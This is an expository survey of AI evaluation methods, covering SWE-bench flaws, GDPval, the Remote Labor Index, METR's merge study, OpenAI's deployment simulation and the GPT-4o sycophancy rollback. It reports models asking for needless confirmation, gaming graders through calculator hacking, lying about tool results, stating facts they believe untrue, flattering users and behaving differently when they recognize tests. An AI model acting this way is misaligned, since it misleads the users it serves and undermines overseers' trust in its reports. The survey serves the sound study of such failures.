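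*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. That is lower than OpenAI's 30%, but it doesn't count weak tests, so the two estimates are closer than they look. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

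Both benchmarks took their tasks from real software projects, which was a large part of their appeal, but OpenAI attributes many of their faults to this. The people who wrote the bug reports could discuss them at length with the people fixing them, and the tests were written to check one particular change. Much of what a programmer needed to know was in those discussions, so a model that received only the report lacked that information.

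## Tests sampled from paid work

SWE-bench covers only programming and grades solutions with automated tests. Other researchers sample a wider range of paid work. They choose occupations from a description of the economy, collect assignments from people who do those jobs, and have experts compare a model's work with a professional's.

### From a description of work to a set of tasks

OpenAI's GDPval follows these steps closely. Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they chose the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. To identify digital occupations, they took each occupation's tasks from O\*NET, a US government database, and had GPT-4o label each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks weighted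 more heavily. The 44 occupations they chose include lawyers, registered nurses, concierges and film editors, and workers in them earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

Patwardhan and colleagues then recruited professionals with at least four years of experience to write tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the professional's finished work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes a task in which an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote from a spreadsheet of prices. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. The published scores come from the public subset of 220, five per occupation.

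GDPval is only loosely a sample of work, because the professionals chose what to write about. It also gives every occupation the same number of tasks, so concierges count as much as registered nurses, although there are far more nurses. Someone interested in one job could look at that job's tasks alone, but five are too few. If a model could match a professional on half of all the work in an occupation, its score on five tasks would have a standard error of 22 percentage points.

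### Blind comparison with a professional

Other professionals from the same occupation graded the work. They saw the request and ranked a set of unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The comparison was not perfectly blind because style sometimes identified the models (Grok occasionally referred to itself by name). Two graders agreed 71% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first results, with graders rating its work as good as or better than the professional's 47.6% of the time. It did especially well on the appearance of documents and slides. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, a fault that a multiple-choice exam could not have revealed. The squares disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its files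 as images before submitting them.

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked experts how serious GPT-5's failures were. The experts rated about 29% of the losing deliverables as unfit for use, including about 3% that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real life. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar." For another 23%, the experts disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's work.

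The win rate doesn't show how much time a model would save, because someone has to check its work. Suppose a professional tries the model once and does the task alone if the result isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate the expected time as:

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the time the model takes, R is the time needed to review its work, w is its win rate, and H is the time the professional would need alone. For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, w was 39% and H was 404 minutes, which gives a total of about 360 minutes. GPT-5 finished its work 90 times as fast as a professional, but using it this way would be only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the professional would have lost time. The formula doesn't account for the damage a catastrophic mistake could do.

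Scores have since risen quickly. According to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, GDPval-AA, in which a language model does the grading (Gemini 3 Pro, as of February). It compares models only with each other and rates them in Elo points, the system used for chess players, so its scores don't show how often a model would match a professional. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 later scored 1861 on the second version of GDPval-AA, over 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

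OpenAI also sells some of the models that GDPval ranks. A competitor's model came top in the first results OpenAI published, which is reassuring, but OpenAI also chose the occupations and the settings for each model. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) adds that the company trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to do better on GDPval, and its performance improved. Outsiders can't tell from the score whether such a model became better at the work itself or only at producing what graders like.

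### Which jobs agent benchmarks cover

Most benchmarks for AI agents cover a much narrower range of work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared 43 of them, with 72,342 tasks in total, to the US labor market. They used O\*NET to build two classifications, one of 23 job families and one of 41 skills. To map a task to these, GPT-5 read its instructions and picked every job and skill that the task involved. To save money, they mapped only a sample of the larger benchmarks, adding tasks five at a time until new ones contributed little, which brought the total mapped to 10,288 tasks.

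They found that benchmark tasks were overwhelmingly concentrated in computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of US employment. Several other fields involve a lot of digital work but rarely appear:

| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Two people checked the mapping on 90 randomly chosen examples. Their agreement with GPT-5 was 90.9% for jobs and 89.3% for skills. Errors at that rate are unlikely to explain the dominance of computing, but they make the smallest shares uncertain. If GPT-5 missed the legal side of even one task in a hundred, the true share for law would be several times larger than reported.

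Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers tend to favor fields where tasks are easy to specify and answers are easy to check. They acknowledge that better programming could speed up other kinds of work, so some emphasis on it is reasonable. But a company that wants an agent to help its managers will learn little from most of these benchmarks.

GDPval had the widest coverage. Its public tasks involved 24 of the 41 skills, more than any other benchmark, and 11 of the 23 job families, the same number as GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. SWE-bench involved seven skills and three job families. This measure is generous, because one task is enough to count a whole job family as covered.

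Researchers can also use O\*NET to build much larger tests. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) derived more than 6,000 text-based tasks from it and collected over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. The study found that AI has mostly improved gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks.

### Whole freelance projects

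Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected whole projects, most of which freelancers had already completed, whereas GDPval's experts wrote their tasks for the test. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. They left out work that requires physical labor, contact with the client or a long wait for results, and work that is hard to inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. They paid freelancers an average of $41 for each old project and kept 240 projects after review. The average project had taken 28.9 hours and cost $633.

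Three evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the human one and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it as equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of evaluators accepted. When the test came out, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic. About 18% of the deliverables had problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 36% were incomplete, including videos that lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

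The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they applied a consistent standard, because nearly all the projects failed. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The low automation rate is still believable, because obvious failures such as empty files take little judgment to reject.

Scores on this test have also risen. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The public ranking, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, lists the same scores, along with 4.17% for the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.6.

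Some of this increase may come from a better setup. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project. The newest agents had up to 24 hours, access to over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized their work so that they could revise it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, because it costs more per token.

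### Why two tests of real work disagree

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Its tools and settings differed between the two tests, but the kind of work probably matters more. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, and its usual output is a text or an office document. The Remote Labor Index has many more projects in design, video, animation and architecture, partly because evaluators had to be able to judge the result by looking or listening. The projects on which agents succeeded were often written reports, data visualizations, images or audio editing.

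The projects in the Remote Labor Index also take people about four times as long as the tasks in GDPval, which Brand and Burnham see as another reason for the low scores. GDPval's results support this, since models won most often on tasks that take people less than two hours. But the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish some coding projects in minutes that would take a person hours. So length alone can't explain the difference in scores between the two tests.

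GDPval's graders were not supposed to know which work came from a person, while the Remote Labor Index's evaluators knew because they used the human work as their reference. This knowledge may have made them stricter with the AI's work, but neither test measured the effect.

A law firm would learn more from GDPval, and an animation studio from the Remote Labor Index, but neither could use that test's overall score to estimate how much of its own work a model could do.

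Automated grading would make such tests cheaper, but an AI judge built by the Center for AI Safety accepted too many projects from newer models. The Center had adjusted the judge to match human results for four older models, which had a combined acceptance rate of 3.3%. People accepted 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.33% of Opus 4.8's, while the judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8%. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, although its 3D model was crude. A judge would have to open the 3D model to notice the difference.

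The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This gives some support to rankings such as GDPval-AA, which also depend on an AI judge, but it does not justify treating an AI judge's pass rate as the share of work that a client would accept.

### One set of solutions and two rules

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ in so many ways that we can't isolate the effect of grading. METR isolated it by scoring the same coding solutions under two rules. A programmer who wants to change a shared project submits a pull request (PR), and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI solutions to 95 problems. Of these solutions, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated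 tests.

Maintainers don't always agree about what to merge, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, without saying who had written what. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions. METR divided each model's merge rate by this figure, so a merge rate of 34% would become 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points lower than the automated score. Even after the adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

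Some of the rejected solutions did not fix the bug, or broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's standards, which the automated tests did not check. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Claude models. Both rules were applied to the same solutions, so the automated score did not reflect these faults.

METR does not conclude that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The models had one attempt, while a human programmer usually revises a solution after the maintainers comment on it, and better prompts might have prevented many of the problems. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

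METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the automated tests. It checked this with 31 failed solutions to 27 problems and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution to only one problem. But the check was small, and OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found many overly strict tests among the harder problems. The true merge rate may therefore be somewhat higher than METR's figure.

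### Tests for a stated use

The maintainers could judge the solutions because they knew what their projects needed. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) argues that evaluators deciding whether to deploy a system should build tests around needs like these instead of relying on general benchmarks. It calls for tests with ecological validity, meaning that they represent the setting where people will use the system.

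Saxon and colleagues' main example is an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a bereavement discount the airline did not offer. A Canadian court made the airline pay. They presume the chatbot used a GPT model with excellent scores on general benchmarks, and they doubt any of those scores could have predicted this mistake. The airline could have found it by going through its own policies and checking whether the chatbot would contradict them.

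To do this on a larger scale, Saxon and colleagues suggest having another language model play difficult customers, such as a panicked traveler or a child playing a prank. A program could check the chatbot's answers against fixed rules. The chatbot couldn't memorize the test because each conversation would be new, and the difficult customers would create situations that a sample of ordinary requests might miss.

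This is a proposal without experimental results, but it is convincing for tasks like customer service, where a company can write its rules down. It would be harder to apply to design work. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for their freelance projects and found that a deliverable could satisfy one and still fall short of professional standards.

Saxon et al. are also too dismissive of general benchmarks, since Zhou et al. and Ho et al. both used benchmark scores to predict results on other tests. But neither showed that benchmarks can predict how a system will perform at a particular company, which is what Saxon et al. care about most.

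### Clear instructions and ordinary cases

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model everything it needs and allow one submission. At work, people often have to find out what a client wants before starting. Experts judged 89% of GDPval's public tasks to be well specified. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

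Brand and Burnham describe APEX-Agents, a test with tasks in banking, consulting and law. It makes the setting messier by mixing the relevant files with files from unrelated projects. The best score in February was 30%. Even in this test, the model can't ask anyone a question or respond to feedback.

Expert grading also takes a lot of time. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every public task and had three people grade each result, which came to 1,980 comparisons per model at more than an hour each. Tests of real work can also go out of date. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has passed. One is to write an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

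A small set of typical assignments contains few rare cases. If a model makes a dangerous mistake on one task in a thousand, it has an 80% chance of making no such mistake on a set of 220. Logs of real conversations provide many more cases without anyone having to write them.

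## Replayed conversations and failures found after release

Messages people sent to one chatbot can be used to test the next. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested new OpenAI models on real conversations between ChatGPT users and older models. They used the new models' replies to forecast how often each would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with real conversations after its release. None of the studies described so far made that comparison.

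### Five steps

The method, which they call deployment simulation, works as follows:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking.
4. Use a fixed grading prompt for each known kind of misbehavior to count how often it occurs. If 20 of 200,000 replies contain harassment, for example, the forecast is 10 per 100,000.
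5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation doesn't show how the user would have responded to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

The data came from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, with about 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and about 700,000 for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues made forecasts for each of the last three models using conversations with the model before it. They tracked 20 categories, including content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment, and deceptive behavior, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 did the grading. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who had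 not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts may not hold for them.

### Ordinary prompts against difficult ones

OpenAI already had another test for forbidden content, Challenging Prompts, whose results it reports in the system cards for its models. These prompts also come from real conversations, but OpenAI selected them because earlier models had responded badly to them. The test covers nine of the 20 categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases.

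Williams and colleagues focus on the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. For example, GPT-5.1 helped with violent wrongdoing in 19.7 of every 100,000 replies, down from 35.2 for GPT-5. The simulation predicted a fall, but GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on the difficult prompts.

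The difference between 12 and 7 is less impressive than it looks. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were in the extremism category, where no model gave an unsafe reply. The scores therefore tied at zero, and the researchers counted each tie as a miss. This is fair, since a test that every model passes can't be used to predict a change, but it's a problem with only one set of prompts. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times.

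Most of these forecasts were also retrospective. The researchers made their forecasts before looking at the real rates only for GPT-5.4, which accounts for four of the 13 cases. Forecasts from the simulation were right in all four, compared with two for forecasts from the difficult prompts.

Predicting a rate is harder than predicting a direction. OpenAI chose the difficult prompts for their difficulty, so a model's failure rate on them is far higher than in ordinary use. To convert one to the other, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

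log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

The researchers had only three earlier models to estimate α and β from, so the line is a rough guide at best. The simulation needs no conversion, and its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the researchers corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result should not be taken as confirming their hypothesis.

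### A forecast of no change

An even simpler method is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. Deployment simulation did not do significantly better than this (p = 0.66), although its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better in 11 of the 20 categories.

The statistical test used a score that measures how surprising the real count is, given the forecast. If the forecast rate is p and the misbehavior occurs in K of N replies, the score is:

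−[K × log(p) + (N − K) × log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. Common kinds of misbehavior can affect the average much more than rare ones, and three categories largely determined the result. The following table lists those three and two others, with all figures given as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
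| Stating facts its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which a forecast of no change would have missed. But its poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled that advantage, and its forecast for calculator hacking made it less accurate overall than a forecast of no change.

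The simulation was closer than the forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues care most about large changes, which is reasonable for a developer deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on cases selected because something changed. It is fairer to say that the simulation can predict a large increase, which a forecast of no change never can, but makes more errors where little has changed.

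The researchers registered one set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and a second on April 20, after making the simulation more realistic but before looking at the outcomes. Neither set did significantly better than a forecast of no change. The second came closer (p = 0.20) until the researchers found that GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts had been miscopied as 74 instead of 267.7.

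The update did not improve every forecast. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. OpenAI expected fewer in practice because it has safeguards besides the model's own training. The updated forecast was 36.5 violations per 100,000, and the actual rate was 63.4.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or about 6.7. This is accurate enough to distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but many of the changes between models were smaller than a factor of 1.5.

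### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, a misbehavior its predecessor had not shown. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking. They later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have found the problem before the real release.

This is the best evidence in the study for sampling tests from use. Nobody had to suspect that a model might misuse a browser in this way, and the old conversations didn't have to contain the behavior, because the new model produced it in response to ordinary messages. But calculator hacking was fairly common, and it was the only significant new misalignment the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period, so this one success in hindsight doesn't show how many rarer problems the audit would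 miss.

The paper classifies calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model exploits its grader, but does not describe the reward that caused it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) adds that the model had learned to use search superficially. This fits OpenAI's earlier explanation that training had rewarded superficial use of web tools. An evaluator who knew about that reward could have used it to derive a test for pointless searches. Replaying conversations made it possible to find the same problem without knowing about the reward.

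The method did much worse at predicting how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The rate for GPT-5.2 had been 11.0, so the method predicted a fall of about 85% when the rate actually more than tripled. The problem was still rare, affecting about one reply in 2,800.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 reply in the simulation to conversations from its own release. Let F be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, S the simulated rate from GPT-5.4's own conversations, and R the real rate. Then:

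F / R = (F / S) × (S / R)

The first factor on the right is the error from using old conversations, and the second is the error from an unrealistic simulation. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation must have contributed a factor of at least eight to the 21-fold error.

The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live product, a difference they have since fixed. That is plausible for calculator hacking, because misuse of a tool probably depends on how the tool is set up. But these results don't show how accurate the forecasts would be after the fix.

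### Simulating the tools

Conversations are harder to replay when the model is an agent that uses tools to edit files or send requests over a network. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an untested model act on live systems would be dangerous. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent.

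To make the responses realistic, the imitating model could see what the tools had returned in the original session and search a database of responses from other sessions. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it had been at the time, and it had read-only access to network services. A separate model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. The simulation fooled it 11.6% of the time without these resources and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. This suggests that realistic simulation is possible even for agents, although simulations that look real to a language model can still produce the wrong rate of misbehavior.

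### Can the model tell that it is a test?

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it, which would make the result a poor forecast. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to say whether transcripts came from real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For conventional tests, including SWE-bench and AIME, the figure was 98.9% to 100%. Its reasoning suggested it relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py."

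Models don't necessarily behave better when they recognize a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a more recent account of its methods, reports that models that often reason about how they are being overseen respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. The tests overstated how often these models would ignore a warning, but they were still useful for ranking them, because models that scored better also tended to do better in real use. OpenAI also cautions that simulated tool responses can contain inconsistencies that reveal the simulation, and that newer models are better at noticing them.

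### The same method with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations.

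The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehavior 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is a modest result, but the WildChat conversations were two to three years old, and in about two thirds of them the user had sent only one or two messages.

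Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to that in real use, so an outsider with access to the model could have found the problem. However, old chats contain few requests that involve tools, and the errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to tool use, such as misreporting completed work, than for the others.

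Outsiders also can't usually read a model's full reasoning, which the graders used to judge whether it was being deceptive. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error for the deception categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. We would expect this, because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

Public conversations also make it possible to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models made by four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehavior. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall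 score may reflect ordinary failures, such as made-up facts, more than the serious ones it is meant to provoke. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favor OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias.

### What carries over to capability tests

Deployment simulation, as OpenAI used it, measures misbehavior, not capability. The Challenging Prompts come from real conversations rather than a standard capability benchmark like MMLU, so the study compares a random sample of use with a selection of its hardest cases. It therefore doesn't show that a sample of use predicts a model's abilities better than a benchmark does. OpenAI also assessed its own models, with its own graders and data that nobody else can check. It published several results that count against the method, which makes the rest more believable,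 but an independent test is still needed.

The problem with selecting difficult prompts probably does apply to capability. Suppose a company collects the spreadsheet questions its current model gets wrong and tries a new model on them. A higher score would show that the new model does better on those questions, but it could still make more mistakes on the questions the old model got right. Testing the new model on a random sample of all the questions would reveal this, and the error rate on that sample would directly estimate how often the company's staff will encounter mistakes.

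OpenAI says that the method could measure any property of a model in use. Correctness would be harder to measure than harassment, though, because a grader can often recognize an abusive reply by reading it, but may need the right answer to recognize a mistake, and conversation logs rarely include the right answer. The user's next message might show whether an answer worked, but the user was responding to the old model's answer, not the new one's. Replaying conversations therefore supplies realistic questions but leaves most of the work of marking the answers.

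A sample can also miss rare failures. OpenAI did not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, and it continues to use adversarial tests for rare but serious risks. Deployment simulation has still become part of OpenAI's release process, and the system card for GPT-5.6 includes a section of forecasts made with it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

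In an earlier release, a problem got past several kinds of test. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

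OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before it released a model update. The updated model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

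None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. An evaluator could have predicted from the new reward that the model would become more agreeable, and tested whether it still told users when they were wrong.

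The prediction follows from the reward alone, so someone could have made it without knowing what happened. It is easier to make in hindsight, though, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. One simple way to test the prediction is to ask the old and new versions to comment on the same bad plan.

The A/B test involved real users with their own questions and still produced a misleading result, which is a warning about use-sampled tests. Its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become part of the reward. If a model learns to win approval by flattering people, a test that counts approval will record the flattery as an improvement. Replaying the same users' conversations with the new version might have exposed the change, but only if the graders judged the replies on something other than whether users would like them.

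The only warning came from testers, who had doubts about the model but could not specify what was wrong. Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers' doubts. Stopping a release whenever any tester is uneasy would also stop many harmless releases, but unease can be a reason to run another test before deciding. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy checks to its pre-release tests and would in future block a release over problems with a model's behavior even if the A/B results looked good.

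## Choosing and combining tests in practice

The testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off had no test for their suspicion. Analyzing a model's training also yields only suspicions until someone turns them into test items. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured how much a simple aid can help people write such items.

### A checklist for people who write tests

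Their method, CheckList, dates from before chatbots, when a language model usually had one job, such as judging whether a review was positive or negative. The evaluator fills in a grid. Each row is an ability that most language tasks need, such as understanding negation, names or the order of events. The columns are three kinds of test:

- a simple example with a known answer
- a change that shouldn't affect the answer, such as naming a different city in a complaint about an airline
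- a change with a predictable effect, such as adding "You are lame," which shouldn't make a message seem more positive

Tests that change a message compare the model's answers with each other rather than with an answer key, so an evaluator could run them on logged messages that nobody has marked.

CheckList exposed failures in abilities that a benchmark already covered. BERT, a widely used research model, correctly judged 91.5% of the benchmark sentences that contained a negation. But it misjudged 84.8% of simple sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon misjudged at least 90% of them.

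To find out whether other people could use the method, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people with experience in language processing and gave them two hours to test a version of BERT that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Six got no further help, six got the list of abilities, and six got the list plus a tool that generates many examples from a template. The table shows the average results per person.

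| | No help | List | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Abilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Tests that found a bug worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the list. People who had it wrote more tests, and about 54% of their tests found a bug, compared with 38% for people without help. The participants rated the bugs themselves, but someone who had written none of the tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

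Ribeiro and colleagues also spent about five hours with the Microsoft team behind one of the commercial systems. The team already had its own tests, including some for negation, and customers had been reporting bugs for years. It still came up with about 30 new tests, ran about 20 of them and found many unknown bugs. This session is weaker evidence than the experiment because it had no comparison group and the researchers helped write the code, but it suggests that the method can help experts with a mature product.

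Six people per group is a small sample, and all the models are old. The list also came from general knowledge of language, so the experiment doesn't show whether a list derived from training would do better. It does show that people working without a list overlook whole categories of failure. No one in the unaided group tested negation, for example.

### Asking a language model to find failures

*Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated search for a model's weaknesses. The model under test first answers questions from an existing benchmark. A second model, the profiler, reads the right and wrong answers along with the reasoning behind them. It then proposes a possible weakness and writes a new question to test for it. The method keeps questions that the first model gets wrong, drops those that are too similar, and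 sorts the rest into groups with a one-sentence description of each.

It found hundreds of these groups, which Brown and colleagues call tasks, in areas such as law, forecasting and common misconceptions. An earlier method had produced only eight broad descriptions. For example, o3-mini tended to state falsehoods when the question repeated an unverified claim.

A wrong answer counts as a failure only if the question is sound and the answer key is right. Brown and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check this for the legal questions. One of their example questions quotes a merger agreement under which a company's statements must be true except for errors too small to have a "Material Adverse Effect." The answer key contradicts the agreement by saying that the statements must be accurate "without regard to any exceptions." If Claude accepted questions like this, some of the reported failures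 were reasonable answers.

The forecasting failures are easier to trust because they don't depend on an answer key. If a model gives event A a 50% probability, and event B a 60% probability if A happens, it should give a 30% probability to both happening. Brown and colleagues averaged five forecasts per question and measured how far the model departed from this rule. On their scale, answering 50% instead of 30% would score about 0.32, just above their 0.30 threshold for a hard question.

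Like OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the questions from these searches can't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. A model that makes random mistakes on 10% of questions will also appear to have weaknesses if someone collects only its mistakes. Checking for a real weakness requires writing new questions of the suspected kind and counting both right and wrong answers. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their question sets are small and noisy compared with standard benchmarks. One run uses about a million tokens of input and produces around 50 usable questions, so the method can identify possible weaknesses with little compute.

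### A procedure in six steps

The evidence so far supports the following procedure:

1. Name the decision that the test should inform, and the claim about the system that the decision depends on.
2. Describe the expected use, including the prompt, the tools, how often each kind of request occurs and what a mistake would cost.
3. List what the system's training predicts will be hard. Add suspicions from other sources, such as complaints, a checklist or an automated search.
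4. Look for an existing benchmark that covers both the expected use and the predicted difficulties.
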